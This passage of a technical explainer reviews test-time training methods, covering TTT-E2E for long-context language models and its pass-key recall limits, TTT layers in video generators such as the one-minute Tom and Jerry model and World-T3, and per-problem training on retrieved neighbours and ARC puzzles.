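The researchers compared several versions on texts of 128 tokens. When the starting weights came from ordinary training, updating the model did only slightly better than not updating it. When the outer loop chose the starting weights to minimise the loss after the updates, the same small network predicted almost as well as a Transformer with full attention, and its loss kept falling as it read further into the text. Both versions used the same update rule, so nearly all the benefit came from how the starting weights were trained.

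Updating after every token is slow, as it was for TTT layers, and the gradient from a single token can by chance be large enough to badly disrupt the weights. When the model instead updated in chunks of 16 tokens, the loss rose through each chunk because the model had not yet trained on the chunk's earlier tokens, and these worse predictions gave worse gradients. The full method therefore adds sliding-window attention, as LaCT does.

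### How TTT-E2E reads a long text

The main version uses chunks of 1K tokens (about 1,000) and a window of 8K. It handles each chunk as follows:

1. The model predicts every token in the chunk with its current weights, while attention covers the most recent 8K tokens.
2. The program averages the next-token losses over the chunk.
3. It computes the gradient back through the last quarter of the blocks, which is eight of 32 in the largest model, and takes one step on an MLP layer in each of those blocks.
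4. The model reads the next chunk with the changed weights.

A text of 128K tokens thus leads to 128 updates. Each updated block also has a second MLP that stays frozen to preserve what the model learned in pre-training. The MLPs are narrower throughout, so the total number of parameters does not grow. The attention, embedding and normalisation layers stay frozen too, because updating them made the outer loop unstable. When the model generates text, it takes an update step each time its output fills a chunk.

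During training, the outer loop minimises the next-token loss over all the chunks, using gradients of gradients to differentiate through the inner loop's updates. The name "end-to-end" refers to both loops because the inner loop trains on the same loss.

Tandon and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 125 million to 3 billion parameters. Each trained first on web text in pieces of 8K tokens, then on books in pieces of the longer length required. The largest trained on 164 billion tokens.

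### How well it predicts text

The first comparison used models with 760 million parameters and texts of 8K tokens. The window covers the whole text at this length, so the first row of the table is also the result for full attention.

| Method | Loss |
|---|---|
| Window attention, no updates | 2.827 |
| Key-value binding (LaCT) | 2.818 |
| Key-value binding, simplified lookup | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss, small MLPs in every block | 2.806 |
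| TTT-E2E | 2.805 |

The full gain of 0.022 lowers perplexity by about 2%. More than half of it came from replacing key-value binding with the next-token loss. The last change made no measurable difference to the loss at this length, but it halved the reading time and raised the number of changing weights from 18 million to 88 million, which matters on longer texts. TTT-E2E without updates had a loss of 2.825, so the altered architecture contributes little by itself.

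The main result is for 3-billion-parameter models on books. TTT-E2E had a lower loss than full attention at every length from 8K to 128K tokens, by about the same margin each time. Plain window attention, Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and key-value binding all fell further behind full attention as the texts got longer.

The competing methods lagged behind, and beyond 32K tokens their losses also rose in absolute terms. Tandon and colleagues explain that a training batch holds fewer texts when the texts are longer, which makes the gradients noisier, and that these methods gained too little from the extra context to make up for it. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the training recipe rather than the limits of the methods' memory.

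The most important setting was the number of weights updated. A 24-block model kept up with full attention on long texts when six blocks were updated, but not when only one or three were. Updating 12 was no better than updating six. Chunks larger than 1,000 tokens hurt the results, while smaller ones used the hardware inefficiently and made training unstable.

It is uncertain whether the advantage would hold in a much larger model. It shrank as models grew to about 760 million parameters and as training data grew to about 48 billion tokens. Beyond that it was nearly level, with a slight further decline as models grew. Tandon and colleagues expect TTT-E2E to follow the same trend as full attention in large production runs, but this extrapolates from 3 billion parameters. The levelling-off also depended on the data, since with an older training set the advantage kept shrinking slightly as the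 number of tokens grew.

### An advantage that begins before the first update

Most of TTT-E2E's lead over full attention comes from the early part of a text. Some of it comes from the first 1K tokens, before TTT-E2E has made any updates. The two models then perform the same computation and differ only in their weights, so memory can't explain this part of the lead.

Tandon and colleagues attribute this to specialisation. The weights of a full-attention model have to work at every position in a text of up to 128K tokens, whereas the starting weights of TTT-E2E have to work only on the first chunk, because updated weights handle the rest. This explanation applies the limited-capacity argument for test-time training on images to positions in a text. It is plausible, but no experiment tested it directly. In the one-weight example, preparing for updates made the starting weight worse on its own,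 but that example had nothing corresponding to position, so this kind of specialisation could not occur.

Near the end of a long text, where memory matters most, TTT-E2E and full attention predict about equally well. Matching full attention with less computation is a considerable achievement for a model with an 8K window, but TTT-E2E's lead in average loss is not evidence of a better long-term memory.

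### Finding a pass-key

Tandon and colleagues also hid a pass-key in a long passage of unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. The table shows how often the 3-billion-parameter models succeeded. The hybrid has one full-attention layer after every five window layers.

| | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the text inside the 8K window, % | 100 | 50 | 25 | 13 | 6 |
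| Full attention, % | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Hybrid of window and full attention, % | 100 | 93 | 88 | 69 | 21 |
| Window attention, no updates, % | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| TTT-E2E, % | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |

TTT-E2E's success rate closely follows the share of the text that its attention window covers. This would be expected if the model could repeat the pass-key only when it was still in the window, and the 128 updates had stored nothing usable about it. Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet and key-value binding did no better at 128K tokens, and two further tests, with hidden numbers and long identifiers, showed much the same pattern.

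One reason is the size of the memory. For every token, full attention in the 760-million-parameter model would store a key and a value of 1,536 numbers each in each of 24 blocks, or 73,728 numbers in total. The 88 million changing weights therefore take up as much room as the keys and values of about 1,200 tokens. A text of 128K tokens is more than 100 times longer, so most of its detail must be lost.

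The training objective is probably another reason. A pass-key appears once among 1,000 other tokens, and their average loss sets the direction of the step. Novels and web pages also seldom repeat a random string from 100,000 tokens earlier, so the outer loop does little to favor starting weights that would preserve one.

Recall varies with the design and the training. At 32K tokens, the LaCT model of Zhang and colleagues found 48% of hidden items, while key-value binding averaged 24% in a similar set of tests by Tandon and colleagues. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* reports over 90% on a pass-key test at eight times the length of the training texts, but a pass-key is among the easiest things to find because it stands out clearly from the text around it.

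Positive results in this area also need checking. The first version of *SR-TTT Does Not Learn Retrieval* (2026) reported that a memory of this kind could retrieve hidden facts, but a code audit traced the result to faults in the training and evaluation. In the corrected experiments, a model that relied on test-time training alone retrieved nothing, at any length.

### What a lower loss is worth

A model can predict a long text as well as full attention does and still retain almost none of its specific details, because the loss averages over all tokens and few of them depend on an exact detail from far back. If one token in 1,000 does, and a model without the detail has a loss 10 nats higher on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.01 nats, about half of what TTT-E2E gained on short texts.

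The updated weights seem to retain the general character of a text. Saka tested this on eight long-context benchmarks, including questions about contracts, court opinions and several linked articles. When the prompt no longer contained the full document, accuracy fell, and updating the weights on the whole document recovered none of the loss. Saka concluded that the updates capture "style and vocabulary, not retrieval". Those models had no outer loop to prepare them for test-time updates, so the result doesn't apply directly to TTT-E2E, but the pass-key scores are consistent with this conclusion.

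A model can also store a fact in its weights without learning when to use it. *Online Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that converted documents into small sets of additional weights. A model with these weights could retain a fact from a passage but give it as the answer to the wrong question about that passage.

To continue a novel or write in the style of a large body of earlier text, a model needs the gist and the habits of what it has read. Checking a clause in a contract or repeating a dose from a medical record requires the exact words, which TTT-E2E would have to look up elsewhere.

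The experiments of Tandon and colleagues also don't reflect how people use language models. They tested only *base models*, which continue text and have not been trained to follow instructions. In their one test of long generation, each model read 8K tokens of a book and wrote another 8K, and the researchers measured how predictable the new text was to a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. TTT-E2E's text scored better than full attention's, and the researchers read about 20 samples, which seemed reasonable. These results offer limited reassurance, because Luo, Li and Ghanem found that a small model was harmed by training on its own output.

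### Fast to run, slow to train

At 128K tokens, TTT-E2E processes a prompt 2.7 times as fast as full attention on an H100 graphics processor. Its time per token stays constant as the text grows. The weights that change are ordinary MLP layers, so standard training software can spread them across several processors, whereas Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet need custom code. Tandon and colleagues did not measure how fast the model generates text, but reasoned that generation takes as long as it does with window attention, plus the time to process each finished chunk.

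Training speed is much less favourable. At 128K tokens, a training step is 1.2 times as fast as with full attention, but at 8K tokens it is 3.4 times as slow, and developers spend most of their training computation on short texts. The slowdown comes partly from computing gradients of gradients, which the fastest attention software does not support. The program also has to recompute intermediate results to save memory, and it does more of this as the text grows.

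They suggest writing new attention software, or starting from an already trained Transformer and using the compute-intensive procedure only at the end of training, but they tested neither idea.

### Adding updates to existing models

Other groups started from existing models. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, updating the last matrix in the MLP blocks and leaving the attention layers unchanged. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

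Sending the next-token loss back through the network would be slow, so each block computes a local target by combining the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) of upcoming tokens in the chunk. Suppose that a text mentions "Ana Kowalski" and later "Ana" again. A memory trained to reproduce the current token would only link "Ana" to itself, whereas one trained on the following token links "Ana" to "Kowalski", which makes "Kowalski" more likely after the second "Ana". The update adds up products of targets and activations, as linear attention does, so it doesn't correct earlier content.

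Researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a further 35 billion tokens, with and without test-time updates. They scored both versions on RULER, a set of artificial long-context tasks that includes finding hidden items.

| Version | 4K tokens, % | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only | 96.6 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| With in-place updates | 96.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 43.9 |

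The gain at 128K tokens is 2.2 points over a model that had the same further training. The larger gain at 64K is somewhat suspect because the comparison model scored lower there than at 128K, which is unusual on a test that gets harder with length.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, compared the in-place method with their own, using the same data and the same amount of computation. They found that the in-place method did not improve on the released models. This conflicts less than it seems to with the results of Feng and colleagues, who had reported changes of between −0.5 and +1.5 points for the Qwen model at lengths of 4K to 32K, the range over which Ouyang and colleagues averaged.

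Ouyang and colleagues changed the target to the vector that the same layer produces at the next position, which already reflects the next token in its context. After the model reads the prompt, a regression on at most the last 8,192 tokens gives a correction to the MLP matrix. The model then writes its answer with the corrected matrix and keeps its full attention record.

RULER scores rose by 2.9 to 4.1 points on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Accuracy on LongBench-v2, a benchmark of questions about real long documents, rose by 5.6 and 3.7 points on the two models tested. These gains are measured against the released models, so they include any effect of the additional training. The comparison between targets controls for that effect, and the next-position target scored at least five RULER points higher than each of the three local mixtures at every length.

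Both methods supplement full attention, so they do not reduce the computation it requires. *Titan-Llama* (2026) replaces an existing model's long-range attention with a memory trained at test time, which makes the model more efficient to run. *Self-Guided Test-Time Training for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) has the model pick out the passages relevant to a question and then trains it on those alone. In its experiments, this selection was a key part of the method's success.

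Some large models already use linear forms of this memory. Kimi Linear, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the Qwen models that Saka tested both use Gated DeltaNet. The hybrids that Tandon and colleagues trained with such layers did no better than window attention at finding a pass-key, so full attention remains the reliable way to recover an exact detail.

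## Generating long videos with layers trained during generation

Video fills a model's context much faster than text does. In *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (Dalal, Koceja and colleagues, 2025), three seconds of cartoon with its written description took 18,048 tokens, and 63 seconds took 341,550, more than twice the length of the longest text in Tandon and colleagues' experiments. In March 2025, the public video services listed in the paper offered clips of 8 to 20 seconds, and none could produce a multi-scene story on its own. Dalal, Koceja and colleagues added TTT layers to a model that generated three-second clips and trained it to turn a storyboard into a one-minute cartoon.

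### How a diffusion transformer makes a video

Most current video generators are diffusion transformers, which *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes in three stages. An encoder compresses a video into a much smaller grid of numbers, the *latent*. In training, a program adds random noise to the latents of real videos, and a transformer learns to remove it. A decoder turns clean latents back into pixels. To make a new video, the program starts from pure noise and runs the transformer many times, removing a little noise on each run. The transformer processes the user's text alongside the video tokens, so the text influences the video.

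Dalal and colleagues used 50 runs per video, each covering the whole video. Ordinary attention compares each token with all the others, so each token needs 19 times as many comparisons in a 63-second video as in a three-second one. They estimated that generating a one-minute video with ordinary attention across the whole video would take 11 times as long as generating the same length in separate three-second clips. But separate clips share no information, so a kitchen could change colour from one clip to the next.

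### Adding the layers to a finished generator

The starting model was CogVideo-X, which has 5 billion parameters. The researchers kept its attention layers but confined each one to a single three-second segment, made up of a paragraph of text and the matching video tokens. After each attention layer they inserted a TTT layer that reads all the segments. Its small model is a two-layer MLP, trained by key-value binding with squared error. A modified block works as follows:

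1. Attention runs separately within each segment.
2. The TTT layer reads the whole sequence from beginning to end, taking a gradient step after every 64 tokens.
3. The same layer reads the result from end to beginning.
4. After each reading, a gate controls how much of the layer's output the block adds to the existing signal.

The layer can read backward because this type of diffusion model produces all the frames together, so the opening can depend on the ending. For the same reason, the layer can update on a chunk before it computes that chunk's outputs, which a language model must not do.

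The gate computes

tanh(α) × TTT(X) + X

with a separate learned α for each number in a token's vector. The new layers start with random weights, and at full strength they would ruin the pictures that CogVideo-X can already make. Every α therefore starts at 0.1, which lets through about a tenth of the layer's output, and fine-tuning can raise or lower it from there.

One compressed frame has 1,350 tokens, so the small model takes about 21 training steps per frame and more than 5,000 per pass through the video. It repeats this training in each of the 50 denoising runs, the first of which starts from pure noise. The changing weights therefore play a different role than in a language model, passing information between parts of an unfinished video instead of keeping a record of finished frames.

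### Seven hours of Tom and Jerry

The training data came from 81 *Tom and Jerry* episodes released between 1940 and 1948, about seven hours in all. Annotators divided them into scenes and three-second segments and described the background, characters, action and camera of each segment in a paragraph of about 98 words. Dalal and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on progressively longer clips.

| Clip length | Tokens | Training steps | Weights trained |
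|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 18,048 | 5,000 | All |
| 9 seconds | 51,456 | 5,000 | TTT layers, gates, attention |
| 18 seconds | 99,894 | 1,000 | TTT layers, gates, attention |
| 30 seconds | 168,320 | 500 | TTT layers, gates, attention |
| 63 seconds | 341,550 | 250 | TTT layers, gates, attention |

The first stage trained the whole model on the cartoon's style. Later stages updated only some of the weights, to preserve what the model had learned in pre-training. Training took the equivalent of 50 hours on 256 H100 processors, or 12,800 processor-hours.

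A user can describe a plot in five to eight sentences, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet expands to about 20 sentences and then into a storyboard with one paragraph per segment. In the sample storyboard, each paragraph set in the kitchen repeats the description of its yellow walls, white cabinets and checkered curtains. Some of the consistency between segments therefore comes from the text, but the TTT layers have to keep details the text doesn't specify consistent, such as the exact shape of a cabinet.

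### What a 34-point lead means

Claude also wrote 100 plots for the evaluation, and each method generated one video per plot. The competing methods used the same base model and fine-tuning but replaced the TTT layers with Mamba 2, Gated DeltaNet, or sliding-window attention over about 1.5 seconds of video. American viewers recruited online saw two videos of the same plot, without knowing which methods had made them, and picked the better one on one randomly chosen criterion.

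The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, a system best known from chess. A lead of D points corresponds to a probability of winning one comparison of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

| Criterion | TTT layers (MLP) | Sliding window | Gated DeltaNet | Mamba 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the text | 1014 | 1016 | 983 | 985 |
| Natural motion | 1039 | 1000 | 984 | 976 |
| Aesthetics | 1037 | 1006 | 993 | 963 |
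| Consistency over time | 1042 | 975 | 1004 | 988 |
| Average | 1033 | 999 | 991 | 978 |

The TTT layers scored 34 points higher on average than the runner-up, sliding-window attention, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Dalal and colleagues consider this lead meaningful in practice, noting that GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 29 points in a public ranking of chatbots. A 55% win rate is still a modest preference, and the scores are reported without margins of error. It would take about 400 votes comparing two methods for a 55% win rate to lie two standard errors above an even split.

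The TTT layers beat the next-best method by 39 points on motion, 31 on aesthetics and 38 on consistency, but were two points behind sliding-window attention on following the text. Their consistency lead over sliding-window attention was 67 points, which corresponds to a win rate of about 60%. In one example, the sliding-window model changed the colour of the house and showed Jerry stealing the same pie twice.

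Gated DeltaNet scored highest in an earlier round with 18-second videos of about 100,000 tokens each. It averaged 1032, followed by Mamba 2 at 1005, TTT-MLP at 1004, TTT-Linear at 1001, sliding-window attention at 993 and attention within segments at 962. TTT-MLP was 28 points behind Gated DeltaNet at 18 seconds but 42 points ahead at 63 seconds. Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern on text, where the MLP version was worse than the linear one on short contexts and better on long ones.

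The comparison does not show that the small model's nonlinearity made the difference. TTT-Linear would have been the natural test, but the researchers dropped it after the 18-second round. The MLP's weights also hold about twice as many numbers as Mamba 2's state, so size could explain part of the gain. The researchers also did not run full attention on one-minute videos, so the gap between it and these methods is unknown.

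### Slower generation and visible faults

For 63-second videos, TTT-MLP took 2.5 times as long to generate, and 3.8 times as long to train, as attention used only within segments. Gated DeltaNet took 1.8 times as long for both. The TTT-MLP times were measured with a custom program that splits the small model's weights across a GPU's cores, because the weights are too large for one core's fast memory. Generation speed matters more than training speed, since the new layers are added only at fine-tuning.

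The videos also had obvious faults. Boxes changed shape at the boundary between two segments of the same scene, a piece of cheese hovered in mid-air, and a kitchen grew much brighter as Tom turned round. Every method produced such faults, and Dalal and colleagues suspected that the base model caused them. The changing boxes also suggest a weakness in the design, since attention stops at each segment boundary and only the TTT layers connect the two sides.

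Restricting the study to one cartoon made it feasible and allowed a fair comparison between memory layers, because all of them had the same model, data and storyboards. The results provide much less evidence about video in general. The researchers did not evaluate realism, which does not apply to cartoons, and they expected their gains to carry over to other kinds of video but did not test this. A model fine-tuned on seven hours of the same cat and mouse can also draw them from its trained weights, without remembering them from earlier in the video. A new character who appears once and returns 40 seconds later would be a harder test of memory, and viewers' general impressions of consistency do not measure it.

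### Generating one chunk at a time

A model that produces all its frames together can't take new input from a user halfway through. Much recent work therefore uses *autoregressive* generation, in which the model generates the video one short chunk at a time, each based on what came before. Zhang and colleagues built a generator of this kind by adapting the text-to-video model Wan 2.1 to use their large-chunk layer.

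Each chunk covers three compressed frames. The layer reads its memory while the model removes noise from the new chunk, but updates the memory only on finished chunks, which keeps noise out of it. Attention covers the current chunk and the one before it. During training, nearly every chunk appears as a noisy copy and a clean copy side by side, so an 8.8-second clip takes up about 107,000 tokens.

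Zhang and colleagues compared denoising loss on 2,000 videos. Their model's loss was close to that of full attention over all earlier chunks, and lower than that of sliding-window attention, alone or combined with Mamba 2. The clips lasted no more than ten seconds, though, and loss is an average. TTT-E2E showed on text that a model can match full attention's loss while failing to retain specific details.

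Generating video chunk by chunk is also difficult because a model trained on real video must continue from its own imperfect output. A small fault in one chunk becomes part of the input for the next. Training on that output at test time could make this worse by storing the faults in the weights.

### Storing an episode in temporary weights

Hong, Liu and colleagues took that risk in *SlowFast-VGen* (2024), about half a year before the minute-long cartoons. Their model generates video in response to typed actions such as "go left". They added a *LoRA*, a pair of narrow matrices whose product adjusts a large frozen weight matrix, and trained only the LoRA during generation.

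After generating each chunk, the program joins it to the previous one, adds noise to both and takes a gradient step on the generator's denoising loss. The program leaves out the action text so that the weights store the path through the scene instead of the link between a command and its result. The method resembles dynamic evaluation of a language model more than a TTT layer, because it has no keys or values and reuses the ordinary training loss.

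With the updates, long videos had an average of 0.37 detected scene cuts, compared with 1.88 without them. These cuts are usually abrupt changes in a scene that should have continued. When the camera left a place and came back, the similarity between the two views was 93.7 out of 100 with the updates and 89.0 without. StreamingT2V, which keeps one early frame as a permanent reference, had 0.89 cuts and a similarity of 91.0. In one example, a scene generated without updates began to deform at frame 96, while the version with updates stayed almost unchanged for about 400 frames and had only minor inconsistencies near frame 900. In the examples shown, errors did not grow rapidly over that length.

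Two planning tasks tested whether the model benefited from being prepared for the updates. In one, a robot had to return cubes to their earlier positions, and in the other, a Minecraft player had to retrace a path. The table gives the distance from the correct positions, so lower is better.

| Method | Robot cubes | Minecraft path |
|---|---|---|
| StreamingT2V | 0.022 | 2.18 |
| No updates | 0.080 | 6.31 |
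| Updates during generation | 0.055 | 2.23 |
| Updates, with the model trained to use them | 0.013 | 1.51 |

For the last row, Hong and colleagues ran the updates on each training episode, saved the LoRA before each chunk, and trained the main weights to predict the next chunk with that LoRA in place. This takes less compute than TTT-E2E's procedure because it treats the saved LoRA as fixed and needs no gradients of gradients. Without this training, the updates did no better than keeping one reference frame.

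### Fitting a generator to a user's references

Temporary training can also adapt a generator to material that a user supplies. *CustomTTT* (Bi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines the look of a subject, taken from three to five photos, with the movement in one reference video. It trains one LoRA on the photos and another on the video. LoRAs trained separately tend to interfere with each other and produce visible faults when used together.

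They first reduced the overlap by finding out which layers control what. When they gave the model a prompt about a koala but replaced it in two layers with a prompt about a tiger, the video showed a tiger. They trained the appearance LoRA on those layers only, and chose different layers for motion. They then ran 30 steps of test-time training, in which the model with one LoRA generates a rough reference and the combined model learns to reproduce its appearance. A second loss does the same for motion.

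Compared with LoRAs on every layer, the full method raised a measure of how well the video matches the text from 0.294 to 0.301. Eleven people rated ten generated videos from 1 to 5, and the average for resemblance to the photos rose from 3.62 to 4.05. These figures combine the effects of the choice of layers and the test-time steps. The evidence for the steps alone consists of sample images. In these, a stone pillar became the tree that the prompt had asked for, but longer training brought back artefacts. The clips last two seconds (16 frames at eight frames per second), and the method doesn't address length.

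*WAM-TTT* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots. It trains a memory on unlabelled videos of people doing a task, then uses that memory to steer a robot whose main model stays frozen.

### Returning to a place the camera has left

A *world model* generates video that responds to a user's movements, as a game does. Its hardest memory problem is showing the same room when the user turns back. *World-T3* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives such a model a TTT memory. When a chunk of finished video leaves the attention window, the TTT layer stores the chunk's features as the value and the camera's viewpoint as the key. To generate a new view, the model looks up the new viewpoint in this layer.

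A smoothly moving camera produces a long run of nearly identical keys, and the online rule described earlier forgets most when keys overlap. World-T3 uses *recursive least squares* instead. For key features φ, value v and weight w, it computes

g = Pφ / (1/w + φ · Pφ), then W ← W + (v − Wφ)gᵀ

The matrix P records which directions earlier keys have used, and g points mostly along the remaining directions. In the earlier example of a two-token memory, where the correct values were 3 and 1, online gradient descent returned 2.52 and 1. With w = 1 and World-T3's starting P, recursive least squares gives W ≈ (2.996, −0.996) after one pass, which returns 2.996 and 1.001.

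The drawback is that each layer must store a second matrix. The rule also fits all the stored pairs together, so their order makes no difference. This works for a room that stays the same, but if someone opens a door, the memory would blend the open and closed versions, except where the learned weights favour one of them.

Wu and colleagues tested six systems on 120 ten-second clips in which the camera moves for five seconds and then retraces its path. They used PSNR to compare the return views with the true scene, and a content-similarity measure to compare them with the matching outward views.

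| System | PSNR, decibels | Similarity | Camera rotation error | Frames per second | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-Fast | 10.59 | 0.858 | 9.8° | 1.6 | 144 |
| HY-World 1.5 | 10.84 | 0.856 | 12.9° | 4.5 | 110 |
| Matrix-Game 3.0 | 11.15 | 0.823 | 11.2° | 7.1 | 76 |
| DreamX-AR | 11.66 | 0.877 | 8.0° | 11.0 | 76 |
| SANA-WM | 13.52 | 0.920 | 3.3° | 14.2 | 48 |
| World-T3 | 18.31 | 0.961 | 1.1° | 20.6 | 54 |

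World-T3 was the only one to run faster than the video's playback speed of 16 frames per second. The increase from 13.52 to 18.31 decibels means that the typical pixel error fell from about 21% of the brightness range to about 12%, a large improvement but still far from an exact match.

Memory accounts for only part of the gap. A camera pointing several degrees off lowers PSNR even if the model recalls the room perfectly, and the rival models made much larger camera errors than World-T3. The test clips also came from the same collection as World-T3's training data. Each clip lasts ten seconds, so the longest interval between matching views is nine seconds. Wu and colleagues show 30-second examples, but the measurements do not establish that the memory lasts for minutes.

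### Caches, retrieved frames and current practice

The alternatives to TTT store information about earlier video outside the model's weights. *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what carries that information. The simplest is a cache of attention keys and values for recent chunks, often with the first chunk kept permanently as an anchor. Some systems compress older entries, and one, Wonder, keeps a sparse selection of distant entries in full. Others store old frames and fetch those whose camera position matches the current view, as Matrix-Game 3.0 does. Still others build an explicit 3D map of the scene.

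Each kind of memory has a typical failure. A permanent anchor frame can bring back an outdated appearance. Retrieval fetches the wrong frame if the estimated camera position has drifted, and an error in a 3D map affects every later view. Stored frames and maps also take up more space as the user explores. Weights updated during generation stay the same size, but nobody can pick out one memory to correct or delete, and a wrong update persists until the weights are reset. A stored frame is probably safer when an exact detail matters, just as full attention is for text.

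Few direct comparisons of these approaches are available. In tests by Wu and colleagues, Matrix-Game 3.0 needed 76 GB and ran at about a third of World-T3's speed, but the two differ in much more than memory. Videos can also be extended without changing any weights. *Pathwise Test-Time Correction for Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2026) reports stable clips of up to 30 seconds with little extra computation and no training.

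Most published long-video systems in 2026 rely on caches and stored frames. One overview table by Chen and colleagues lists 46 representative methods for preserving motion, story, and cause and effect, and for keeping long generation stable. Only three of them, including SlowFast-VGen, hold any memory in weights.

According to *LongTake* (2026), developers usually build a long-video generator in three stages. They fine-tune an ordinary diffusion model to work chunk by chunk, convert it into one that needs only a few denoising steps, and then train it on its own output. In the last stage, *A Mesh to Remember* (2026) explains, the model continues from chunks it has generated itself, as it will in use, while a teacher model that processes whole clips supplies the training signal. A cache of earlier keys and values connects the chunks. A model trained this way can in principle generate video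 for as long as the user wants, but the cache limits how much of the earlier video it can access.

Developers who use test-time training now tend to add it to this recipe. World-T3 goes through all three stages and uses its memory only for chunks that have left the cache. *DexWorldModel* (2026), which is for robots, keeps a long-term copy of the changing weights and a working copy that it uses while predicting the next images and action. HippoCampus, another system in the survey, keeps its video model frozen and combines three kinds of memory: a window of recent frames, compressed tokens for older frames, and a small set of changing weights for the whole video.

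## Training a language model on each problem it is given

Unlike a long text or video, a single puzzle or maths question is usually too short to supply its own training data, so a program must first find or create related material to train the model on. It can retrieve similar texts, use worked examples that come with the problem, or let the model attempt the problem and reward the better attempts.

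### Similar texts from a database

Local learning goes back to statisticians in the 1970s, who fitted a new model around each query. Tandon and colleagues explain that this lets even a linear model follow a highly nonlinear pattern, because each fit has to be accurate only near its query. In 1992, Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik applied the idea to handwritten digits. They trained a network on all the digits, found the training images closest to each test image, and retrained only the network's last layer on those neighbours. Bottou recalls in *Locally Regularized Learning Systems* that the error rate was 3.3%, lower than that of any earlier system on that benchmark. The method was slow, and within three months a colleague had reached 2.5% with a better way of measuring the distance between images.

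Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, did the same for text. Their database was the Pile, with 210 million sequences. For each test text, the system does the following:

1. It converts the text into a vector and finds the 50 sequences whose vectors are closest.
2. The model takes one gradient step on each neighbour, starting with the nearest. Long neighbours need several steps.
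3. The model predicts the test text, and the program restores the original weights.

The model trains on text that somebody else wrote, using the ordinary next-token loss. Results were significantly worse when training ended with the nearest neighbour, perhaps because the first step has the most influence and should use the best example.

The table shows the loss of a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. Dynamic evaluation here means training the model on the first half of the test text and predicting the second half.

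| Text | No updates | Neighbours in the prompt | Dynamic evaluation | Training on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.85 |
| GitHub code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 1.29 | 0.51 |
| Enron e-mails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 0.81 |
| BookCorpus2 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

Training on the retrieved neighbours clearly beat putting them in the prompt, but the comparison favoured training because GPT-2 reads only about 1,000 tokens at a time, so most of the retrieved text did not fit. The result shows that training can use more material than a short prompt can hold. It is weak evidence that training would also beat prompting in current models, which could read all 50 neighbours at once.

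GPT-2 gained most on material it had not seen in pre-training, such as code. GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model pre-trained on the whole Pile, gained less, so the neighbours retrieved from the database partly made up for missing pre-training. Some of the gain may come from near-copies, since about 4% of sampled validation texts had an almost exact match in the database.

Training on poor neighbours can raise the loss, as it did on BookCorpus2. Nearest-neighbour search may also return duplicates, so if the database holds ten copies of a page, the model may take ten steps on the same text. *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time* (2024) replaces the search with SIFT, which selects informative texts and avoids redundant ones. SIFT improved results more consistently than nearest-neighbour search. Its uncertainty estimates also predicted how much training would help, so a program can use more computation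 where the expected gain is larger.

### A puzzle's own examples

Some problems come with solved examples, such as the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives two to seven pairs of coloured grids, before and after some unstated change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The answer must match exactly, and the solver gets two attempts.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a language model separately on each puzzle. An invented example uses 2 × 2 grids, with digits for colours and a slash between rows.

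| Pair | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 2 / 0 0 | 2 1 / 0 0 |
| B | 3 0 / 4 0 | 0 3 / 0 4 |
| C | 5 0 / 0 1 | 0 5 / 1 0 |
| Test | 6 7 / 8 0 | ? |

The rule is to mirror each grid from left to right, so the answer is 7 6 / 0 8. The method reaches an answer in four stages.

1. *Leave one out.* The program hides C's second grid and asks the model to produce it from A, B and C's first grid. It does the same with A and with B. Swapping the order of the two visible pairs doubles the three exercises to six.
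2. *Augment.* It makes more exercises by rotating, flipping or recolouring every grid in an exercise in the same way, up to 250 exercises per puzzle.
3. *Train.* The model goes through the exercises twice. Only a LoRA changes, and every puzzle gets a new one.
4. *Vote.* The updated model solves several transformed copies of the puzzle, and the program reverses each transformation and counts the answers. It keeps the three most common answers for each transformation, then submits the two most common overall.

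For instance, a clockwise quarter turn changes the test grid to 8 6 / 0 7. The rule for the turned grids is to mirror them top to bottom, which gives 0 7 / 8 6. Turning that back gives 7 6 / 0 8, which counts as a vote for the right answer.

The true answers to the examples replace the missing label, so the training signal is accurate as long as the augmented pairs still share a consistent rule. The quarter turn changed the rule, but it turned the visible pairs too, so the prompt shows the new rule. Without those pairs, the training data would contradict itself. Turning pair A gives 0 1 / 0 2 → 0 2 / 0 1, whereas the original rule maps the same grid to 1 0 / 2 0. This may partly explain why training on single pairs, with no others in the prompt, solved 18 of 80 test puzzles, compared with 29 for the full method.

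Akyürek and colleagues also used riskier augmentations, such as shifting grids by up to four cells. If the rule is to slide a shape to the edge of the grid, a shifted example shows the shape stopping short, and the model trains on the wrong rule. They did not measure how often this happens. On balance the augmentations helped, since removing them all reduced the number of puzzles solved from 29 to 13.

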